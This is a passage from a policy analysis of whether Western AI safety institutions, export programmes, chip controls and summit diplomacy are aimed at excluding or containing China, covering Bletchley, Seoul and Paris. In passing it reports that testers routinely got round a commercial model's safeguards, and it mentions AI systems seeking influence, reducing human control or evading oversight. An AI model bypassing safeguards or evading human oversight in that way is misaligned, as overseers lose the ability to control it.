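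DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports three guesses that observers made in private about China's absence. Bureaucratic friction may have kept Beijing from setting up an institute in time. The organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina concludes that "the back story remains unclear", but thinks the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason.

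According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said, shortly before the network's launch, whether it would create an institute. France had not officially named one either. If these governments could join based on their intentions, the lack of an institute can't have been the only obstacle for China, which already had several state-linked laboratories doing similar work.

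American politics probably explains more. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant, because Washington had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. In a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, stressed that China's Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road", as TIME reported. This quotation would help a Chinese critic most, because a senior American used the language of rule-writing to open a body devoted to AI safety. But Schumer had no say over the membership, and the officials who had a say spoke differently.

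Raimondo, whose department convened the meeting with Blinken's, sounded more conciliatory than she had in 2021. In a September 2024 Associated Press interview, quoted in ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, she said that organisers were still working out which other scientists might come. She also said that "every country in the world" should be able to agree on the risks of applying AI to nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. The US Department of Commerce then announced that "scientists from non-Network governments" would attend, and DigiChina confirms that some Chinese experts joined some sessions.

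So the organisers included Chinese scientists but left out the Chinese government. They would have had little reason to include the scientists if they only wanted to contain China, but if their sole concern was reducing catastrophic risk, they would have wanted the government too, since Chinese companies build some of the most capable models and the risks cross borders.

There is a safety argument for limiting a rival's involvement. Institutes learn how to draw out a model's hidden capabilities and how it might help with a cyberattack, and Adan and colleagues point out that such knowledge could help a competitor build stronger systems or cause harm. Some of it is classified. To address this, they proposed tiers of membership, with China as an associate or individual Chinese institutions as observers in working groups. The members' published lists do not show that they adopted the idea in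 any form. The safety argument would justify withholding certain test results from Beijing, but it would hardly justify excluding China from discussions of how to word a guideline.

American ambition is also evident in the network, but part of it is directed at Europe. A CSIS report presents the network as an opportunity to "extend U.S. leadership in global AI governance", and its main example is the EU AI Act. European officials were about to write detailed codes for developers of the largest models, nearly all of them American, and the network would give Washington a way to influence those codes. Microsoft, which funded the report, had an obvious interest in that outcome.

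The members also did work that is hard to explain as a pretext. TIME reports that in the week of the launch, the American and British institutes published early findings on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its biological and cyber capabilities. They found that testers could "routinely" get round its safeguards. Publishing this about a leading American product was awkward but not very damaging, because earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. Amodei, who was on a panel at the meeting, supported mandatory testing, which Anthropic was better placed to meet than most smaller rivals.

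### China's counterpart

ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that the scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, urged China in July 2024 to set up an institute so that it could take part in the network. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared the following February at the Paris AI summit.

CnAISDA links eight existing institutions, among them Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Its first website was only in English and described its job as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutes abroad. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, found few signs that CnAISDA would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do. Some of its member institutions separately test models for dangerous chemical advice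 and for answers the government thinks harmful to China's image.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget, although an official from the state planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) gives the theme of CnAISDA's launch as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", which is not especially about danger.

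Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mainly to participate in global discussions, while several of the experts who lead it seem sincerely worried about catastrophe. It is fairer to say that these experts found a sponsor with a different motive than to call the association a pretext for gaining influence. Western institutes may well have come about in a similar way, and critics in Beijing should allow for that.

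CnAISDA has not brought China into the network. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the United States and Britain had already done with their own institutes. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The role is somewhat like the one the United States held as first chair. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the members were still the original ten when they met in Seoul in 2026.

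China remains outside the network, although the lack of a safety institute no longer explains why. India is outside too, even though it is a democracy, belongs to both the Quad and the Global Partnership, and has a safety institute according to Singer and colleagues. The network has admitted no new members since its launch, so China's continued absence could mean that the network is closed to everyone, that its members are refusing China in particular, or that Beijing never asked to join.

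Being outside the network puts China at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than the word "exclusion" suggests. The network's first guide to good practice, completed in 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results and bring out a model's full abilities. The guide is public, so Chinese laboratories can use it, but they had no official part in deciding what it recommends. If regulators or buyers later treat it as the normal way to test a model, the ten members will have written a rule that China did not help to draft.

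Beijing usually prefers UN bodies open to every state, but it has also founded an organisation of its own. In October 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun invited more countries to join it, according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). It had 38 members by August, when *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) described an American draft letter warning 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. If Washington sends the letter, it would be clearer evidence of an intent to isolate China than China's absence from any of the six groups.

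## Trade measures: exporting American AI and restricting chips

The US government has put the denial claim, that it wants to slow China's AI development, into a regulation. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. According to the rule, new restrictions will "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced AI models on American chips. China is the most important of those countries. In the same week the department published a list of American AI packages for sale abroad. But Washington has also let powerful chips into China in return for a share of the revenue, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to contain China.

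### The American AI export programme

President Trump ordered the export programme on 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan. The programme exports the "American AI stack", a package of American chips, data centres, models and applications. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it launched that October, and its aims are American leadership and less foreign dependence on adversaries' AI.

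The terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "full-stack" package has five layers:

1. hardware, including chips, servers and cloud services
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security
5. applications for a particular field, such as health care or farming

A group of companies must cover all five, although a customer may buy only some of them. The lead company must be American and have no foreign parent. Foreign companies may join, but American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, and Americans should normally own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. A foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model for its own home country if the commerce secretary finds it serves the American national interest.

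Chinese-controlled companies cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners, and no package may include an open model from a Chinese developer. The hardware rules are looser. A group must disclose any hardware from a Chinese-controlled supplier, which implies that it may use some.

The groups chosen for the programme get introductions to foreign governments, priority in export licensing and faster referral to federal lenders. They can ask for loans, guarantees, equity or political risk insurance, but the programme does not commit any money, and each agency decides under its own rules.

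Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the administration now uses instead of "AI".) The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) counts 19 lead companies.

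These designations are not sales, since a group could apply without a buyer, and Stan's report names no buyers. Applications for single deals opened only on 30 November. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had already warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

The big agreements have come from separate negotiations. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes one from 23 November, under which Washington will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to a Qatari state company, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies.

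### How a sale spreads standards

William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge of the programme, wants the next generation of AI infrastructure to run on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration. Selling the equipment abroad can spread the standards. Suppose a health ministry buys a package for its hospitals. American officials prefer packages whose security matches guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or a comparable framework, so the system probably comes with an American checklist, which the ministry's engineers learn. When the ministry next buys software, it copies the checklist into the tender so that the new programs will work with the old, and every bidder has to comply, including local and Chinese ones. The country has then adopted an American standard without signing a treaty or passing a law.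 Chinese equipment can spread Chinese standards in the same way.

Export licences can impose rules more directly. The Qatari deal sets requirements for physical and remote access to the chips and for customer checks, and American officials will monitor compliance. Qatar agreed, but it had little room to refuse if it wanted the chips.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, roughly "silicon peace", is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chain behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. In August 2026 the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US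 Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

China is not a member of Pax Silica, and much of the initiative's purpose is to reduce reliance on Chinese minerals and manufacturing. The United States has a defensive reason to want this. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, which it later suspended under a truce with Washington. Pax Silica is therefore good evidence that the United States wants a supply chain without China, but weaker evidence that it wants to hold back Chinese AI.

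The membership also differs from that of the groups that appealed to shared democratic values. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies. The members can offer money, minerals, factories or engineers.

### Chip controls since 2022

The main controls date from 7 October 2022. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes limits on advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking for China and a few other countries. The limits also cover some foreign products made with American technology. Officials justified the limits by saying China could use such chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. They also cited human rights abuses.

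Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason than keeping chips out of Chinese missiles. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, a goal that concerns China's whole industry.

The controls depend on a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2023, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. The 2022 rule also covered how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with the same processing speed but slower connections.

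In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that gap with three new rules. The National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* lists them as covering chips, chipmaking equipment and additional blacklisted companies. Nvidia then designed the H20, which rates only about 2,400. The department issued further rules in December 2024, whose stated goal, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, was to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips used in AI. These rules also added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

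The Biden administration's last major measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, came closest to being justified by catastrophic risk. It would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) describes the rule's stated goal as keeping such models from malicious actors while supplying trusted countries. The White House warned at the time that powerful AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

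Policy on sales to China then changed several times. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, which in effect stopped sales. It reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to license the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. The H200 has the same processing rating as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. Trump defended the decision as good for American jobs and taxpayers.

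| Measure | Reasons officials gave | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 and October 2023 | Weapons, military decision-making, human rights abuses | Military use |
| Chipmaking controls, December 2024 | Impairing China's production of advanced chips used in AI | Military use and technological lead |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Keeping advanced models from malicious actors | Catastrophic misuse |
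| Export programme, July 2025 | American leadership, less dependence on adversaries | Economic lead |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Secure supply chains | Economic security |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | American jobs and revenue | Economic gain |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Weapons, espionage, cyberattacks, disinformation | Military use, with some overlap with catastrophic misuse |

### The rule on remote access

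Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent one in a foreign data centre. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

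Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its December 2024 model, V3, on 2,048 H800s, so the rule would cover a cluster well under half that size. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

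The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips, so operators have to check who owns their customers. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new chip controls. These duties bind companies in many countries without the approval of any international body, which makes them a clearer case of writing global rules than anything in the export programme.

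Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent and the supplier meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Department cites the risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group, and Indonesia and Brazil are large democracies, so neither membership of such a group nor shared values guarantees access.

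The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. These systems are a profitable use of AI, so the exemption suggests that the government is not trying to damage Chinese technology companies in every way it can. Licence applications will also get case-by-case review instead of automatic refusal. But the rule applies to civilian companies as well as military suppliers, and Morrison Foerster sees the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit China's access to computing power for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes".

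The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for restricting chips include more effective weapons of mass destruction and "targeted cyber-disruption". These overlap with catastrophic misuse, but the Bureau is mainly concerned with what a hostile state might do, and its examples do not include people losing control of AI. The rule containing these reasons also formally abolished the unenforced control on model weights, which was more obviously connected to catastrophic risk.

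The rule's authorship is also unusual. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ranked China pulling ahead in AI above safety as a risk. Keeping the lead was therefore probably one of the rule's aims, however much the military reasons also mattered.

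### The annual defence bill

Congress wants to go further, and in July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

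On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, "signaled his support" for the chip measures proposed for the defense bill, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. The most important of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. As of 4 December the final text had not appeared, and the measures were not law.

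Members of both parties are pushing for stricter controls. Scott is a Republican, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi when the two met in September. Many members of Congress evidently do not trust the president to keep chip restrictions in place on his own.

### Military use and time for safety

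The military argument for the controls is reasonable but too broad. A chip that trains a chatbot can also train a system that picks targets or finds weaknesses in a power grid, and an American exporter can't check what a Chinese customer does with it years later. If Chinese companies share technology with the armed forces, banning sales only to military buyers won't stop the military from benefiting. But almost any advanced computing could eventually help an army, so the same argument can justify holding back a whole industry.

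Another defence is that a lead gives developers time for safety work. If American developers are a year ahead, they can spend some of that year testing a dangerous model without a less careful rival overtaking them. If they are only a month ahead, they may feel they have to release it. The logic is sound, and someone who sincerely fears catastrophe could hold this view. It also implies that the leader will slow down at some point, and Amodei called for both the lead and the slowdown in his essay.

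American officials mostly ask for a lead in AI without asking for a slowdown. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the remote-access rule because it would strengthen national security and "help protect America's lead in the AI race". He did not mention using the lead to make AI safer. Until Washington commits to using some of its lead that way, Chinese critics have good grounds to treat this defence as a justification for the controls rather than the motive behind them.

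Beijing's usual complaint about overstretching national security has some merit, given the breadth of the November rule. But China's own rare earth controls of 2025 weaken the complaint, since they also invoked national security and applied to products made abroad.

### Permitted sales and the idea of a plan

The H200 decision does not fit well with a consistent American plan to contain China. Washington spent three years keeping such chips out of China, then offered to allow their sale in return for a quarter of the revenue. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China while professing to want to win the AI race. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company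 called Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly going on to China.

A Chinese critic could reply that selling Chinese developers older chips could also keep them behind, by reducing demand for Huawei's. Howard Lutnick spoke of getting these developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing seems to have had a similar concern. In July 2025, after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. The authorities later discouraged companies from buying it, so some of China's shortage of American chips has been Beijing's choice.

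But if both bans and sales count as containment, no American chip policy could be evidence against the containment claim. More plausibly, several groups want different things. Nvidia wants the Chinese market, security officials and many members of Congress want to close it, and Trump has sided with each at different times. The denial claim still holds, because the sales are not on ordinary commercial terms and the best chips remain off limits. But the record does not support the idea that every administration and department has followed one plan.

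Fear of a catastrophe from Chinese frontier models can't have been decisive in December 2025, because a government that chiefly feared one would not have sold China the means to train those models for a share of the revenue. But the officials who imposed the controls did not generally use that fear as a pretext. Except in the unenforced Diffusion Rule, they mostly cited weapons, spying and the American lead, and a Chinese critic can quote those reasons without having to uncover a hidden one.

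## Invitations and signatures at the AI summits

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on selling AI chips to China. Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo shared a stage at Bletchley Park in England with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, and their governments signed the same warning about AI. Bletchley was the first of four global AI summits, followed by Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Most of the governments' decisions about whom to invite, whom to send and what to sign are on record.

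| Summit | Who invited China | Chinese attendance | China and the main texts | The US and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Vice minister Wu Zhaohui, on the first day and, according to his ministry, at a closed meeting on the second | Signed the Bletchley Declaration; did not join the plan for testing new models | Both joined both |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Ministers' session, but not the leaders' session; rank unclear | Signed neither government text; one Chinese company joined the company commitments | Both signed both government texts |
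| Paris, February 2025 | France | Vice premier Zhang Guoqing | Signed the final statement | Neither signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Rank unclear | Endorsed the New Delhi Declaration | Both endorsed it |

The hosts sent the invitations, so the guest lists are poor evidence of what Washington wanted. American officials could decide only whether to attend alongside China and sign the same statements, and at Bletchley they did both.

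### The argument over inviting China

James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, confirmed China's invitation to the UK AI summit in September 2023, during a row over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks if it excluded a leading AI nation, according to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the governing Conservative Party, had already objected that China was not part of the "free world" and that engaging with it made Britain look weak. He later said the government's stance "smells of appeasement", according to The Independent.

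Liz Truss asked Rishi Sunak, her successor as prime minister, to withdraw China's invitation. In a letter quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She also reminded him that Britain had decided in 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks, and thought the same concerns should have guided the guest list. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes widespread criticism of the invitation, including from Sunak's own party.

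Sunak (2023) answered the critics on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, arguing that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He called the invitation right but not easy. A week later, after the declaration was signed, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that "both were wrong", referring to those who had said not to invite China and those who had said it would never agree to anything.

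In letters and interviews, Truss and Duncan Smith argued for excluding China and gave its political system as a reason. But neither was in government, and the government invited China anyway. The claim that the West wanted to exclude China is therefore true of some prominent politicians, but the invitation counts against it.

The invitation is also modest evidence against the pretext claim, because Sunak took a political risk in making it. He could have met only with allies, as the G7 did, and avoided a fight within his party. But he also stood to gain from Beijing's presence. Chatham House thought the summit could help Britain assert itself in AI governance, and a text signed by both Washington and Beijing would be a bigger achievement for the host than another agreement among allies. In the speech defending the invitation, Sunak also promised that leadership in safe AI would bring Britain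 jobs and investment. He could therefore have invited China whether he believed in the danger or mainly wanted prestige.

His description of the danger is slightly better evidence of sincerity. He warned about chemical and biological weapons and said that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely. But he also told the public not to lose sleep over that last risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He did not propose new laws. Someone exaggerating a threat to justify controls would have had little reason to add these qualifications.

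### What China signed at Bletchley

China, the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 1 November. The text, published by the British government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable general-purpose models. It names deliberate misuse and failures of control as the main sources of substantial risk, and lists cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. One reason it gives for worry is that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

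The governments promised to identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies in response. They set no limits on training or releasing a model and appointed no inspectors. The declaration mentions human rights and fundamental freedoms but not democracy, which was prominent in the founding texts of the Global Partnership on AI and other groups that China had not joined.

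China thus signed a Western government's warning of catastrophe, though it also had reason to sign just to keep a place in the discussions. Its signature is not evidence for or against the claim that AI safety is a pretext, because that claim is about Western motives.

The Chinese reaction mixed pride and resentment. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) quotes Li Zonghui, a law scholar in Nanjing, who expected people to look back on the declaration as the origin of AI governance. In the same article, Qin An of the China Society of Police Law accuses the "like-minded" countries of following an American strategy to form a "small circle" against China. A year later, China's leaders were still repeatedly praising Bletchley's role in international AI governance, according to *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024) by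 Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. Singer also credits Britain with acting as a bridge between Washington and Beijing.

In his speech at the opening session, Wu said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which Henshall and Gordon interpret as an allusion to American chip controls. He also defended the release of open models. These help developers who are trying to catch up, but some Western experts consider them easy to misuse. The declaration does not mention export controls, and the United States did not relax them.

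Experts disagreed about whether cooperation on safety could survive such a dispute. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security thought it unlikely, since the United States had declared "something close to economic war on China". He also reported that American diplomats commonly complained that China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems. Robert Trager of Oxford University was more hopeful, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons although they were on bad terms. That precedent shows that rivals can cooperate against a danger, but both superpowers already had nuclear weapons, so the treaty did not require either to accept a permanent disadvantage. China could fear that an AI agreement combined with chip controls would leave it permanently behind.

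Drexel also raised the possibility that Beijing might support strict international safety rules to slow American developers if it concluded that export controls had made it impossible to keep up. A Chinese call for such rules would then face the same doubts as a Western one.

### Who drafted the declaration

Chinese critics could object that Britain invited China only to endorse an agenda that others had written. The record supports much of this. Britain published the summit's five objectives on 4 September 2023, about two weeks before Cleverly publicly confirmed China's invitation. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, and another covered research on testing models and developing new standards. British officials also drafted the communiqué and sent it to the other participants. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan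 and Deutsch, 2023) describes a draft dated 16 October and a plan to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before delegates arrived.

The negotiations did change the text. Comparing the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quote with the published declaration shows several softer phrases.

| British draft, 16 October | Published declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
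| "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The last change is the most substantial. The draft described AI systems that pursue power for themselves, a scenario that worries many safety researchers. The published version keeps the warning of catastrophic harm but describes a system that fails to do what people intend, a description that could also apply to a much more ordinary malfunction.

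No public account identifies who asked for these changes. China may have asked for them, but so may any of the other governments, some of which were more interested in AI's present harms or its benefits. The European Commission is less likely to have asked, since Milligan and Deutsch report that it wanted the agreed approach to cover loss of control.

Two other features of the declaration suit Beijing. Governments may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which leaves China free to keep political content in its own safety rules. The declaration also supports helping developing countries build their capacity in AI. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports that the Chinese delegation called for greater representation of those countries in AI governance. But Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria had their own reasons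 to want the passage on developing countries, and Washington and London were as unwilling as Beijing to let foreigners write their laws. Britain's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) attributes the wish to allow for national differences to many participants.

China also had some leverage because Sunak wanted every government at the summit to sign, and a public refusal by Beijing would have vindicated critics of the invitation. But being able to refuse a text gives a government much less power than choosing its subject. In terms of discourse power, China was closer to a rule taker than a rule maker at Bletchley, although the text contained hardly any rules. This supports the claim that Britain aimed to write global AI rules, but it is weak evidence about the United States, whose officials also signed a British draft.

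Sunak gave China a more lasting role in one part of the agenda. He proposed an international report on the science of AI safety, modelled on the UN climate panel's work, and said every country had agreed to nominate experts. The British government commissioned the report and chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. China could nominate an expert to the advisory panel on the same terms as the other countries. This gave Beijing no control over the conclusions, but Britain would not have offered the seat if it had been trying to keep China out of the discussion of catastrophic risk.

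### The closed meetings on the second day

The way Britain treated China on 2 November gives the exclusion claim more support. Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called "a small group of like-minded senior representatives", and Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. The day before, British deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden had told Bloomberg that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. The Global Times linked this remark to earlier reports that Britain had considered keeping Chinese delegates out of half the sessions for fear of spying.

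Wu may have attended the ministerial meeting on 2 November after all. His ministry said the next day that he had, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry referred questions about his absence from public events to the British government, which declined to comment on individual countries. Reuters suggests that protocol may partly explain the absence, because Wu was junior to the others present.

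China did not join the day's main agreement. *Safety Testing* (2023), a British statement on the session, records that ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading AI companies on the importance of working together to test new models. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Most of the companies were American, and none was Chinese.

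There was a practical case for a smaller group, because the companies were promising governments access to unreleased models and were unlikely to offer it to a rival state. But Italy, Japan and Singapore joined although none of the companies came from those countries, so the governments Britain included are better described as "like-minded" than as those with a leading laboratory to supervise.

Even so, the evidence that Britain excluded China from the testing plan is incomplete. The Chinese ministry declined to say why it had not agreed to the plan, so it is unclear whether Britain asked it to. Beijing may not have wanted to commit to independent tests of Chinese models. The reports do show that Britain included China in the general discussion of AI's dangers but kept most of the practical work on testing among friendly countries. The later network of safety institutes followed the same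 pattern.

### Seoul's three texts

The second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced two government texts and a separate list of promises by companies. People who say that China did or did not "sign at Seoul" often treat these three documents as one.

According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, on the first day. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Sunak chaired that session by video. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the organisers followed the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministerial meeting. Beijing therefore could not sign the declaration, which called for cooperation partly to promote democratic values. China was clearly excluded, but only from one session, and the hosts also left out most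 other governments, including India, which had signed at Bletchley.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which affirms the need to cooperate on safe and trustworthy AI. Their plans were more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. According to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), they would develop guidelines for testing and try to define thresholds at which an AI system poses a "severe risk", for example because it can evade human oversight.

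China attended the ministers' session but did not sign the statement. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) lists 19 governments among the main participants, and comparing that list with the statement shows that the other 18 all signed. They included Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so China's political system does not explain why China did not sign.

Beijing may have found the thresholds too intrusive, disliked some of the wording or expected little influence over the work that would follow. The hosts may also have shown it a finished text too late to change. Neither the hosts nor Beijing gave a public explanation at the summit. If China refused to sign, that counts against the claim that it was excluded. Staying out of a practical plan that Washington accepted in Seoul also complicates Beijing's claim to support broad cooperation on safety.

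Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and a laboratory in the United Arab Emirates, made the third set of promises on the opening day. The UK government announced that they had agreed to publish how they would handle severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. No Chinese company had joined the testing plan at Bletchley, so Zhipu's signature was a step towards including Chinese companies. More companies have since signed, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

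These promises are also weak evidence that a company, Chinese or American, is sincere. Each firm chose its own thresholds, no regulator enforced them, and signing was good publicity. The American signatories gained by showing governments that voluntary measures could work, while Zhipu gained international standing as a responsible developer.

That standing did not protect Zhipu from American trade restrictions. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, the blacklist that already included Huawei, on the grounds that its research helped to modernise China's military. The decision supports the denial claim and shows that signing a safety pledge did not secure a Chinese company access to American technology. It does not make the pledge a trick, because the British and South Korean governments had sought the company's signature, the US government imposed the restriction,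 and the pledge never included an offer of chips.

### Why China signed in Paris and the US and Britain did not

France dropped "safety" from the title of the summit it hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025 and co-chaired with India, calling it the AI Action Summit. China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member who was much more senior than Wu.

The final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers only civilian uses of AI. Its signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, according to CGTN's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025). Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* lists wider access to AI among their priorities.

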